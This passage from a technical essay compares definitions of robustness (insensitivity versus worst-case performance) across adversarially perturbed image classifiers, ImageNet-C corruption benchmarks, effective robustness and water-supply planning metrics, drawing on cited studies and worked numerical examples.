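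Casadio and colleagues trained small networks on images of clothes and German traffic signs, then used a program that mathematically checks all permitted perturbations. Networks trained towards the Lipschitz bound met the limit on total change for 100% of the clothes images and 97% of the sign images, compared with 0.5% and 0% for ordinary networks. None of the networks met the Lipschitz bound for any test image.

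A buyer who needs a miss rate below 10% can accept a jump from 1% to 9%. The jump matters more to test engineers, because they could not predict it from tests at 150 and 101 metres.

### A definition that requires both

The definition that Wang and colleagues use, which requires both properties, has three numbers, ε, l and t. It calls a system robust if

- |h(ξ) − h(ξ0)| ≤ lε for every ξ within a distance ε of ξ0, and
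- h(ξ) ≤ t for every ξ in Ξ.

Here ξ0 is the true condition, which could be anywhere in Ξ, so the limit on change has to hold around every condition in the set, not just a nominal one. Wang and colleagues conclude that it is better for robustness if the loss has a Lipschitz bound and also stays below t.

This conclusion holds only if the limit on change applies at every scale. If ε is 10 metres of visibility and l is 1 point per metre, the definition allows a change of 10 points, so the jumping detector passes despite its 8-point jump. If ε is 1 metre, the definition allows a change of only 1 point, and the detector fails. A claim that uses this definition should therefore include ε as well as l and t.

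The combined definition rejects detector A and, at small ε, the jumping detector. Rejecting A is clearly right for a buyer with a threshold of 10%. Rejecting the jumping detector makes sense mainly if somebody has to predict its performance from an estimate of the conditions, which is the situation Wang and colleagues have in mind.

### What the loss is compared with

Wang and colleagues point out that a design's performance can change little and still be much worse than that of the best design available. They therefore prefer a version that compares each design with a benchmark b, the lowest loss that any design achieves in the true condition. This benchmark is the same for every design.

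Suppose that only losses above the benchmark count as deviations. The designer then looks for the design with the smallest l that satisfies

h(x, ξ) − b ≤ lε, for every ξ within ε of ξ0

For a given design, the smallest possible l is its worst loss minus b, divided by ε. Since b and ε are the same for all designs, ranking designs by l gives the same order as ranking them by worst loss. The design with the smallest l is therefore the minimax design. Minimising deviation from a fixed benchmark and minimising the worst loss are the same problem, provided the threshold is high enough not to rule out the solution.

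The three invented detectors illustrate this. Clear weather is the reference condition, and C has the lowest miss rate there, so b is 1%.

| Subtracted from each miss rate | A | B | C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 8 | 20 | B, A, C |
| Best miss rate in clear weather (1%) | 11 | 7 | 19 | B, A, C |
| The detector's own miss rate in clear weather | 0 | 6 | 19 | A, B, C |
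| Best miss rate in the same condition (regret) | 11 | 4 | 12 | B, A, C |

Subtracting each detector's own clear-weather miss rate (12% for A, 2% for B and 1% for C) changes the order. A detector can then score better by doing worse in clear weather. If B were damaged so that it missed 8% of pedestrians in clear weather, its largest rise above its own clear-weather miss rate would fall from 6 points to zero, although it would be no better in any condition. Its largest deviation from the fixed benchmark would still be 7 points.

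Regret subtracts from each miss rate a number that depends on the condition but not on the design. Here it ranks the designs in the same order as minimax, but it doesn't always. If A missed 14% in every condition, its largest regret would be 13 points, and it would rank behind C on regret even though C's worst miss rate, 20%, would still be the highest of the three.

The equivalence with minimax also depends on ignoring improvements. Suppose night is the reference condition. Detector D misses 5% at night and nothing by day, while E misses 8% at night and 6% by day. The benchmark is D's 5% miss rate at night. If deviations in both directions count, D's largest deviation is 5 points and E's is 3, so E counts as more robust even though it misses more in both conditions. Wang and colleagues consider two-sided deviation natural in statistics, where an estimate can be wrong in either direction,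 but say that one-sided deviation may be preferable where performance matters.

Once improvements no longer count against a design, the two definitions differ only in their reference point. Insensitivity compares a design with its own starting performance, while worst-case performance compares every design with the same number, which can be a benchmark, zero or the threshold. A supplier that promises "a drop of at most 5 points" therefore needs to name the starting level. The supplier is promising insensitivity if that level is its own result, but a miss rate that never exceeds 7% if the level is a published miss rate of 2%.

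### Three definitions for classifiers

The same question about the reference point arises for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions of a successful attack in the research literature. Let f(u) be the model's answer for an input u, c(u) the correct answer, and u′ the perturbed input. The attack succeeds under each definition if:

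- Prediction change: f(u′) differs from f(u), the model's original answer.
- Corrupted instance: f(u′) differs from c(u), the original correct answer.
- Error region: f(u′) differs from c(u′), the correct answer after the perturbation.

Suppose a warning system must output "near" if a pedestrian is less than 20 metres from the car and "far" otherwise. Pedestrians are equally likely to be at any distance from 10 to 30 metres, and the perturbation is a step of up to 1 metre towards or away from the car. The table gives the share of pedestrians for whom some permitted step counts as a failure.

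| Model | Wrong without a step | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect: "near" below 20 metres | 0% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Late: "near" below 18 metres | 10% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| Constant: always "far" | 50% | 0% | 50% | 55% |

When a pedestrian steps from 20.5 to 19.5 metres, the perfect model correctly changes its answer from "far" to "near", but this is a failure under both the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. The late model still answers "far", which is now wrong, but this is a failure only under the error-region definition. If a pedestrian starts at 19.5 metres, the late model answers "far" before and after any permitted step. It is wrong from the start, so it fails under the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions, but not under the prediction-change definition, because its answer never changes.

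Prediction change is a form of insensitivity, so a constant model gets the best possible score. A perfect model scores best under error region, which is a form of worst-case performance. Corrupted instance is a hybrid, because it counts errors but defines them by the original input's label, which may be wrong for the changed input. The usual robust accuracy score for image classifiers is also a hybrid of this kind.

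Diochnos and colleagues also explain when the definitions agree. If no permitted perturbation changes the correct answer, the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions are the same. If the model is also right on all the original inputs, the prediction-change definition agrees with them too. Both conditions are plausible for a good image classifier when the perturbations are too small for people to notice. The first condition fails in the warning example, because a step can change the correct answer for the 10% of pedestrians who start between 19 and 21 metres away.

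When the conditions fail, the results can differ widely. Diochnos and colleagues tested this on rules that answer "yes" only if all the listed features are present, with 100 possible features. The learning algorithm started with a rule that listed all 100 and removed any feature that was absent from a "yes" example. When the correct rule listed 20 or more features, "yes" examples were so rare that the 7,232 training examples almost never included one, and the algorithm kept the full list.

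They then measured robustness as the average number of features an attacker had to change. If the correct rule listed 20 features, the learned rule scored about 50 under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, but only about 10 under the error-region definition. An attacker could add whichever of the 20 features were missing, usually about ten, which changed the correct answer to "yes" while the learned rule still answered "no". The other two scores were higher because the learned rule so rarely answered "yes".

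The definitions disagree more as perturbations get larger. If pedestrians can step more than 5 metres, the constant model ranks above the perfect one under the corrupted-instance definition. In the extreme case where any input can turn into any other, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) finds that a constant answer is optimal under the corrupted-instance definition and the correct rule is optimal under the error-region definition.

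Researchers still use the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions because they are easier to apply. Prediction change needs no correct answers, and corrupted instance needs only the correct answer for the original input. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) acknowledges this advantage of corrupted instance before choosing the error-region definition for its theory. Error region requires the correct answer for every perturbed input, which usually means asking people. Diochnos and colleagues accept that the easier tests can serve as approximations, but they keep the definition of robustness separate from the method of estimating it.

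Some researchers define robustness by unchanged predictions alone, as in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with certified robustness. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) rejects this definition as insufficient, because a constant classifier would satisfy it.

Casadio and colleagues, by contrast, defend comparison with the model's own output. Developers often train a network with two penalties, one for wrong answers and one for sensitivity. If the sensitivity penalty also uses the correct label, a network that is stable but wrong is penalised twice, and the developer can no longer control the two goals separately. This is a good reason to keep the measurements separate during training, but a buyer still needs to know both results.

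Casadio and colleagues also consider a limit on changes in confidence and a requirement that the class stay correct, and show that neither implies the other. Suppose a network correctly classifies a handwritten digit as a 7 with 51% confidence, and its confidence may change by at most 5 percentage points. One perturbation lowers its confidence in 7 to 49% and changes the answer to 9, which satisfies the limit but makes the class wrong. Another raises its confidence to 91%, which violates the limit although the answer is still 7.

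Logically independent properties can still improve together. On the pictures of clothes, the network trained towards a Lipschitz bound classified 34% of test images correctly under every permitted perturbation, compared with 1.5% for an ordinary network. Casadio and colleagues note that their theory does not predict this.

### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, connect insensitivity and worst-case performance with an equation:

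robust error = natural error + boundary error

Robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy. Natural error is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong without any perturbation. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for a permitted perturbation to change its answer. Every input counted in robust error is counted in exactly one of the other two, so robust error equals natural error plus boundary error for any classifier.

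If two classes are equally common and a classifier always gives the same answer, the equation reads 50% = 50% + 0%. The classifier has no boundary error because it has no boundary, yet it gets half of the inputs wrong. For the three warning models, the corrupted-instance figures split in the same way:

- Perfect: 10% = 0% + 10%
- Late: 15% = 10% + 5%
- Constant: 50% = 50% + 0%

Boundary error measures sensitivity only for inputs that the model classifies correctly before they are perturbed. It equals the robust error only if the model makes no natural errors. A developer who reports a low boundary error without the natural error leaves out part of the worst-case result.

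Zhang and colleagues used the equation to design a training method called TRADES, which penalises both wrong answers on the original inputs and differences between the model's outputs on original and perturbed inputs. A setting called λ controls the balance between the two penalties. TRADES won a 2018 competition on adversarial images with about 2,000 entries. It also reached about 57% robust accuracy in a setting where the earlier defences that Zhang and colleagues cite reached at most about 47%.

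Zhang and colleagues used an artificial problem to show that accuracy and robustness can conflict. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into intervals of width ε whose correct answers alternate between positive and negative. A perturbation of up to ε can move any input into a neighbouring interval. The most accurate possible classifier has a natural error of 0% but a robust error of 100%, while a classifier that always answers "positive" has an error of 50% on both measures.

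This conflict comes from which label the classifier's answer is compared with. When a perturbation moves an input into the next stripe, the correct answer changes, and the best classifier changes its answer to match. Robust error counts the new answer as wrong because it compares that answer with the original input's label. Under the error-region definition, the best classifier has no errors, with or without perturbations.

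Pang, Lin and colleagues make a general version of this objection in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022). They find it paradoxical that a model can reproduce the true probabilities exactly and still not be optimal under the usual robust error. Their alternative error compares the model's output for a perturbed input with the true probabilities for that perturbed input. A model that reproduces the true probabilities exactly then has zero error, so it is optimal.

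Pang and colleagues also prove how far apart the two measures can be. Let R be the usual robust error, S their alternative, and C the average over inputs of the largest change that a permitted perturbation can make to the true probabilities. If all three use a proper measure of distance, then

|R − C| ≤ S ≤ R + C

If perturbations never change the truth, C is zero and the two measures agree. In the warning example, C is 10%. The late model has an R of 15%, so its S must lie between 5% and 25%, and the table shows 20%. A model with an R of zero would have an S of exactly C, so reducing R to zero can produce a model that fails to respond to real changes. In a small demonstration by Pang and colleagues, C was about 0.12. After training reduced R to roughly that level, R kept falling but S began to rise.

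But developers rarely know the true probabilities near each training example. Pang and colleagues first tried to estimate how these probabilities change, but the estimates were too noisy, so their practical method minimises an upper bound on S instead. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) proposes requiring a constant answer only where the best possible classifier also gives one, but concedes that nobody can calculate this requirement directly from a sample of data. These proposals remove the conflict that the definition creates, though a model trained on limited data may still have to give up some accuracy for robustness.

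### Excessive invariance

A model is excessively invariant if it gives the same answer even though the right answer has changed, as the late warning model does when a pedestrian steps from 20.5 to 19.5 metres. The model passes a test that checks for changed predictions, despite this error.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for this fault in models that recognise handwritten digits. For each of 100 test images, an algorithm searched for a similar image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original. No pixel could change by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then classified a mix of altered and unaltered digits.

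At least 70% of the people labeling the images agreed on a new digit for 37% of the algorithm's images and 88% of the handmade ones. The researchers then tested a model on the same images. Its developers had proved that it would classify at least 87% of test images correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the algorithm's images, the model's label matched the original label 96% of the time but the human label only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it matched the human label only 12% of the time.

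The developers' proof was mathematically correct, but it used the original image's label for every altered version. Those labels would all be right only if no permitted change could turn one digit into another. Many permitted changes could, so the model was provably insensitive to changes that should have altered its output.

Other robust models had the same problem. Where an alteration within the 0.4 limit had changed people's answer, an undefended network agreed with the new answer 51% of the time, while five robust models did so 8% to 27% of the time. Three of the five were defended against smaller or different kinds of alteration, so this comparison is less direct than the one with the certified model. In a more controlled comparison, Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of models against progressively larger alterations and found that those trained against larger ones agreed with people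 less often.

Tramèr and colleagues attribute the result to the way researchers measure distance between images. Suppose the smallest change that turns a particular 3 into a 5 has size 0.3. A model that gives the same answer for all changes up to 0.4 will get that 5 wrong. A model that does so only up to 0.2 may misclassify an image that differs by 0.35 but is still clearly a 3. No single limit avoids both errors unless the measure puts every version of the 3 closer to the original than any other digit. They prove that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task.

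Ordinary test scores may not reveal the fault, because standard datasets are too tidy. For example, the number of bright pixels predicts an 8 fairly well in this digit dataset, and small changes to the image don't affect it much, but it isn't what makes a digit an 8 to a human reader. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data made the models agree with people more often, but models trained against large perturbations still did worse than the undefended network.

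A later experiment suggests that developers can reduce both kinds of error if they have the right labels. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports relatively high robustness to both when a network trains simultaneously on perturbations that should change its answer and ones that shouldn't. Training on one kind and then the other worked less well. The paper also finds that the algorithm from earlier work mislabeled some of its images, and it uses human labels instead. The mislabeling doesn't undermine Tramèr and colleagues' accuracy figures, because those also came from human labels.

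*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) reports excessive invariance in networks that classify items partly by their links to other items. An attack on such a network adds or removes links. If an item has only two or three links, a few changes can replace its whole neighbourhood, and the item may then belong in a different class. Gosch and colleagues generated artificial graphs from known probabilities, which let them calculate when the most likely class changed. All the networks they assessed kept their old answers beyond that point, and this excessive invariance made up a considerable part of what standard tests had counted as robustness.

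They gave the networks the known classes of other items in the graph, which significantly reduced excessive invariance without lowering accuracy or resistance to ordinary attacks. They also proved that, for a newly added item, one classifier can achieve both the best accuracy and the best robustness, provided the definition of robustness accounts for changes in the correct class.

Models that interpret pictures and text can give the familiar answer even when the problem has changed. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested models on altered pictures of well-known subjects, such as a puma with five legs. The models counted correctly 17% of the time, and about 75% of their answers matched the unaltered version. In *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), small but crucial changes to elementary school problems often lowered accuracy by more than 60%, because models repeated the standard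 solution.

More recent models did better but still had the problem. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compares real riddles with questions that look like riddles but contain no trick. Nine leading models answered 84.9% of the riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the plain questions, and they looked for a trick in about half of the plain questions. Part of the gap may come from memorization, because the real riddles were probably in the training data. One of the nine, Gemini 3.1 Pro, switched to straightforward reasoning on a large majority of the plain questions.

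## Whether the definitions choose different designs

Two definitions can be logically independent and still lead to the same design. If the models that make the fewest errors in bad conditions also lose the least accuracy there, a buyer can use either definition and get the same model. Researchers have compared the rankings that the two definitions produce for image classifiers and for plans to supply water or prevent floods.

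### Corrupted photographs

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test image classifiers. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a harder test called ImageNet-C, which alters ImageNet's test photographs in 15 ways, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Developers were not supposed to train on these corruptions, because the test was meant to measure how models perform on unfamiliar ones.

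Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark divides each model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If E(s, c) is a model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, then

corruption error = [sum over s of E(s, c)] / [sum over s of AlexNet's E(s, c)]

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruptions. A second score first subtracts each model's error rate on clean photographs:

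relative corruption error = [sum over s of (E(s, c) − clean error)] / [the same sum for AlexNet]

The relative mCE is the average of this ratio. The mCE reflects how many errors a model makes on corrupted photographs, and the relative mCE reflects how many errors the corruption adds. AlexNet scores 100% on both by definition, and lower scores are better.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
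|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8% | 104.4% | 117.9% |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5% | 123.3% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% | 122.9% |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8% | 81.6% | 111.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7% | 103.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4% | 84.6% |
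| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

ResNet-50 is far better than AlexNet on mCE but slightly worse on relative mCE. For example, averaged over the five severities, JPEG compression raises AlexNet's error rate from 43.5% to 60.7% and ResNet-50's from 23.9% to about 46.7%. ResNet-50 still makes fewer errors, but its error rate rises by about 23 points, compared with 17 for AlexNet.

Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that greater accuracy explained most of the improvement in mCE. This finding is useful to a researcher who wants to know what the newer designs had achieved, but it isn't a reason to choose AlexNet over ResNet-50, which made fewer errors on clean photographs and on all 15 types of corruption.

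Both scores are averages, so neither measures worst-case performance. However, the published figures show that the worst corruption type for both AlexNet and ResNet-50 was impulse noise, which scatters wrongly coloured dots over the picture. AlexNet's average error rate on it was 92%, and ResNet-50's was about 77%. Ranking the two networks by their error on their worst corruption type therefore gives the same order as mCE.

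Hendrycks and Dietterich also made short sequences in which a photograph changes slightly from frame to frame, and counted how often a network's top prediction changed. On average, ResNet-50's prediction changed 58% as often as AlexNet's. ResNet-50 is therefore less sensitive than AlexNet if sensitivity means changed predictions, but more sensitive if it means added errors. Two measures of insensitivity can rank networks differently from each other, as well as from a worst-case measure.

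The last four networks in the table beat all the earlier ones on both mCE and relative mCE, so the two scores don't conflict there. Changes in training can also improve both scores. A copy of the ImageNet-C leaderboard on the software index Ecosyste.ms lists an mCE of 53.6% for a ResNet-50 trained on pictures heavily altered with DeepAugment and AugMix. Its clean error was 24.2%, slightly higher than the ordinary ResNet-50's, so greater accuracy on clean photographs can't explain the improvement.

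### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, look for a better way to separate robustness from accuracy. They begin with two hypothetical models, one whose accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on a new set of pictures, and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. They would call the first more robust because it loses 5 points instead of 14. A buyer who needs the best accuracy on the new pictures would choose the second, which scores one point higher on them.

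They then compare each model with what is normal for its standard accuracy. Models that do better on the standard test usually also do better on new pictures. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) describes how researchers turn this pattern into a prediction. They convert each accuracy x to ln(x/(1 − x)), a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, and fit a straight line to the results of models trained on ImageNet. Let β(x) be the accuracy on new pictures that the line predicts for a model with standard accuracy x. Then

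effective robustness = accuracy on new pictures − β(standard accuracy)

Suppose the line predicts 68% for a model with 80% standard accuracy and 81% for a model with 90%. The first model's effective robustness is then 7 points, and the second's is −5 points.

A training method can raise effective robustness and still make a model worse on both sets of pictures. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which is accuracy on the new pictures with the method minus accuracy without it. They consider a method useful only if it improves both measures.

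In one experiment from a study of 204 models, adversarial training improved one measure and worsened the other. The experiment grouped neighbouring video frames that look almost the same to people, and scored each model on the frame in each group where it did worst. Adversarially trained models did 6.7 points better on these worst frames than the line predicted, which gave them high effective robustness. But among ResNet-50 models, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the worst frames by an average of 8.5 points. A researcher might keep working on adversarial training because of its effective robustness, while a buyer who cared about the worst frames would choose a model trained without it.

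This is the most direct evidence from image classification that using a different definition can lead to a different design, because accuracy on the worst frame is a worst-case measure for each group. But the definitions don't always conflict. On a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, one adversarially trained model did 22.7 points better than predicted and 5.7 points better than its ordinary counterpart.

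Most methods made little difference to how well models handled natural changes in the pictures. One of the tests was ImageNetV2, a set of photographs that other researchers had gathered by repeating the procedure behind the original ImageNet test. People do about equally well on both sets, so harder photographs are unlikely to explain a large drop in a model's accuracy. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only weakly correlated with effective robustness to artificial corruptions (0.24) and almost uncorrelated with effective robustness to adversarial attacks (−0.05). A buyer who picks a model by its ImageNet-C score may therefore gain little when the photographs change naturally.

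Larger and more varied training sets helped in several cases, but only slightly. One of the best models lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6. Another, trained on 300 million images, scored slightly below the line. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) finds that enlarging a training set doesn't change effective robustness if the mix of pictures stays the same.

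CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and captions from the internet, did much better. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that two CLIP models were significantly above the line on all the natural ImageNet variations it examined. However, the original ImageNet test is not CLIP's nominal condition, as it is for ordinary ImageNet models, which learned from similar data. A small drop between two ImageNet tests is good news for anyone who will use CLIP on such pictures, but it doesn't show how CLIP performs on pictures unlike its own training data.

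Newer vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, have the same problem with the reference point. A useful figure for effective robustness would need a baseline of comparable models and a shared nominal condition, and both are hard to establish when developers train on different data. Researchers still test methods for these models on the ImageNet variations. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (2025), for example, uses ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2 to check whether a method for detecting errors still works when the images change. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) warns that models with strong results on familiar data may degrade sharply on medical images, charts or screenshots, and that benchmarks rarely vary the wording of questions systematically.

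### Ten metrics and three water systems

Water planners have compared the definitions more systematically. They can simulate every plan in every scenario and then apply several robustness metrics to the same results. McPhail and colleagues describe each metric as a calculation in three steps:

1. Convert the performance figures. The planner can leave them unchanged, turn them into regret, or record only whether they meet a threshold.
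2. Select scenarios, such as the worst one, the worse half or all of them.
3. Combine the selected figures into one number, for example by averaging them or measuring their spread.

Maximin, the worst-case rule for payoffs, scores a design by its performance in its worst scenario, so there is only one value and nothing to combine. Minimax regret scores a design by its largest regret in any scenario. The mean-variance metric uses performance itself, as maximin does, but takes it from all scenarios and combines the average with the spread.

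McPhail and colleagues classify eleven metrics in this way and compare ten of them on plans from earlier studies:

- Adelaide, Australia: 72 plans for new water sources, such as desalination plants and rainwater tanks, in 125 scenarios. The performance measure is the share of years in which supply meets demand.
- Lake Como, Italy: 19 policies for releasing water from the lake, in 28 climate scenarios. One measure is the share of days without flooding, and the other is the average share of irrigation demand that the lake's managers can meet.
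- The Waas, an imaginary river modelled on part of the Rhine delta: 11 flood-protection plans in 3,000 scenarios. The measures are flood damage and casualties.

For any two metrics, they counted the pairs of plans that both metrics put in the same order. These are the results for maximin and four others:

| Metric compared with maximin | Adelaide, supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Waas, damage | Waas, casualties |
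|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over scenarios | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Mean-variance | 41% | 98% | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Minimax regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Undesirable deviations | 41% | 98% | 15% | 85% | 78% |

In the mean-variance row, the high agreement with maximin outside Adelaide mostly means that plans with good averages also had good worst cases. It is weak evidence that insensitivity and worst-case performance agree, because mean-variance combines the level of performance with its spread, and in these data the level dominated. Mean-variance ordered between 95% and 100% of pairs the same way as the plain average did.

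The undesirable deviations metric is closer to insensitivity. It adds up a plan's shortfalls below its own median across scenarios, so a policy that met only 30% of irrigation demand in every scenario would get a perfect score. For irrigation from Lake Como, this metric and maximin ranked only 15% of pairs of policies in the same order, so the policies that delivered more water in the worst scenario usually fell further below their own median. Someone who chose a policy for its stability would probably have given farmers less water in the worst scenario.

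McPhail and colleagues attribute this result to the region's snow. Warming reduces the snowmelt that fills the lake before summer, but the timing varies between scenarios and affects some release policies more than others. For flooding, the same 19 policies in the same 28 scenarios gave 98% agreement. Whether the definitions conflict can therefore depend on the performance measure, even for the same designs and conditions.

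The low figures for Adelaide have another cause. In the worst scenario, many of its plans had a reliability of 0%, meaning that supply fell short of demand every year. Maximin ranks all these plans as equal, and a pair that ties under one metric counts as a disagreement unless it also ties under the other. The 72 plans form 2,556 pairs. If 55 plans tied at zero, those ties would make up 58% of the pairs. Much of the disagreement therefore arises because maximin can't separate the plans, not because it ranks them in a different order. A planner who required reliability above zero in the worst scenario would reject all the plans that tied at zero.

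Ranking nearly all pairs of plans in the same order doesn't guarantee the same decision either. The 11 Waas plans form 55 pairs, so 98% agreement means the metrics disagreed about one pair. If that pair contained the two best plans, the planners would build a different plan depending on the metric, but a disagreement near the bottom of the list wouldn't affect their choice.

### When rankings agree

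McPhail and colleagues found that two metrics are more likely to agree if their three steps are similar and if the same plans do well across scenarios. The third step, combining the figures, had the most influence, but metrics that share it can still disagree. Maximin and maximax, which judges a plan by its best scenario, both use a single unchanged figure. They agreed on only 49% of pairs for Adelaide and for flooding at Lake Como, but on 95% for damage along the Waas.

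McPhail and colleagues also say that if one plan does better than another in every scenario, all metrics will rank the two in the same order. This is correct for worst-case performance, average performance and regret, but not for measures of change. ResNet-50 made fewer errors than AlexNet on every type of image in the test, yet its relative mCE was higher. Mean-variance and other two-sided measures can also penalise an improvement.

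A short calculation shows when a ranking by performance drop will differ from a ranking by worst-case loss. For each design,

worst loss = nominal loss + largest increase in loss

If two designs have the same nominal loss, the one whose loss increases less also has the smaller worst-case loss, so both definitions rank the designs the same way. The rankings differ when one design's loss increases more than the other's, but by less than its advantage in nominal loss. Under JPEG compression, ResNet-50's error rate rises by about 6 points more than AlexNet's, but it starts almost 20 points lower and so ends 14 points lower.

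The two definitions are therefore most likely to lead to different choices when the candidates differ widely in nominal performance, as an old model and a new one might. Before debating definitions, designers can compare the candidates under each condition. If one is better under all of them and costs no more, the only reason to prefer the other is valuing stability for its own sake.

When the order varies between conditions, McPhail and colleagues advise planners to choose a metric that suits the decision. A city that must always have enough water needs a pass-or-fail measure. If the consequences are severe, the metric should give more weight to bad scenarios. Regret is suitable if planners worry about paying for infrastructure that turns out to be unnecessary.

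### Several requirements at once

Public services usually have several requirements, and a plan that satisfies one may fail another. *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (Herman, Reed and colleagues, 2015) studies drought planning in the Research Triangle region of North Carolina. A plan sets the level of risk at which each utility restricts water use or buys water from its neighbours. It also sets how much each utility saves or spends on insurance to cover drought losses.

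*Problem framing challenges for water systems planning under change* (Reed and Herman, 2016) compares two regret measures with two satisficing measures. It lists three of the utilities' requirements: reliability above 99%, restrictions in fewer than 20% of years, and worst-case cost below 5%. Only one of the four measures, a satisficing measure that covers several requirements together, led to a plan that met all three.

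Testing the requirements together matters because a plan may fail different ones in different scenarios. Suppose a plan meets the reliability requirement in 95% of scenarios and the limits on restrictions and cost in 90% each. It could meet all three in anywhere from 75% to 90% of scenarios, depending on how much the failures overlap, which can't be worked out from the three separate scores.

The result partly follows from the way Reed and Herman judged the plans, since testing them against the utilities' requirements favors a measure built from those requirements. The result is still a useful warning, because the other measures selected plans the utilities would have found unacceptable. Herman and colleagues recommend a satisficing measure over several requirements, which planners should work out carefully with the people concerned. They also found that the choice of plan depended on how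 planners generated the candidates and which uncertainties they examined, as well as on the robustness measure.

### The same threshold, different plans

Planners who agree on a threshold can still choose different designs. In *Comparison of Robust Optimization and Info-Gap Methods for Water Resource Management*, Roach, Kapelan and colleagues planned 50 years of water supply for Sussex North, an area in south-east England. They combined 72 sequences of river flow with 4 projections of demand to make 288 scenarios. A plan passed a scenario if the risk of a shortage was no higher than it had been over the previous 50 years.

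This risk is the share of days with a water shortage multiplied by the total shortage. The historical record had 20 such days out of 18,263 and a total shortage of 388 million litres, which gives a limit of 0.425.

Roach and colleagues then compared two ways to count the scenarios that a plan passes. In their version of robust optimisation, they counted passes among all 288 scenarios and searched for plans that combined a high share of passes with a low cost. In their info-gap analysis, which works outwards from a best estimate, they started with a scenario of medium severity and moved to neighbouring ones, stopping when no adjacent scenario passed.

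The info-gap plans cost more than the robust optimisation plans at every level of robustness. The info-gap plans regularly included a large new reservoir at the start, which would supply 26 million litres a day and cost £47.8 million to build. The robust optimisation plans repeatedly included a scheme to reuse treated waste water, which would supply 19 million litres a day for £36.7 million, and added smaller sources later.

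The difference arose mainly because the severity ranking ignored when droughts occur. A plan that adds most of its water late can fail in a mild scenario with an early drought but pass in a harsher one with a late drought. Suppose there are seven scenarios in order of severity, and a plan passes all except the fifth. Robust optimisation gives it six out of seven, or 86%. An info-gap analysis that starts from the fourth scenario stops at the fifth, so it counts only four passes, or 57%. If the target is 80%, robust optimisation accepts this plan, but info-gap requires a more expensive one that also passes the fifth scenario.

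Both methods used a threshold, so this study doesn't compare insensitivity with worst-case performance. Stricter versions of robust optimisation require plans to pass in the worst scenario, but the version used here didn't. The two methods also assessed different candidate plans, because the optimisation program developed its own while the info-gap analysis used 28,000 generated at random. Roach and colleagues thought this difference had little effect in such a small case, but they wanted tests on more complex systems before generalising from their results.

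### Comparing AI models in the same way

Pairs of AI models can be counted in the same way. The first seven networks in the ImageNet-C table form 21 pairs, and mCE and relative mCE put 12 of them (57%) in the same order. Adding the last four networks raises the agreement to 46 of 55 pairs (84%). Only the list of networks changed, so neither percentage is a general rate of agreement for AI models. The percentages for Adelaide, Lake Como and the Waas aren't general rates either.

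The water studies show that changing the metric can reverse a ranking even when the designs, conditions and performance data stay the same. This result is not specific to water, and the ImageNet-C scores confirm it for classifiers. Only results for current AI models can show how often it happens among them.

Worst-case rankings are also harder to obtain for AI models that face attackers. The planners gave every plan the same list of scenarios, and rainfall doesn't depend on which plan a city chooses. An attacker can study a particular model and look for inputs that defeat it, so testers have to search for each model's worst case separately. Suppose model M's true accuracy under attack is 50% and model N's is 55%. If the testers' search misses some of the successful attacks, they might measure 62% for M and 58% for N. They would then choose M, even though they had used the right definition.

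## Which conditions to include and what including them costs

A worst-case claim covers only the conditions in its uncertainty set. Detector C, for example, passes only if the set leaves out fog. A company can make almost any product look robust by removing conditions from the set, and a critic can make it fail by adding more. Engineers therefore argue about which conditions to include and how much performance to give up to handle the least likely ones.

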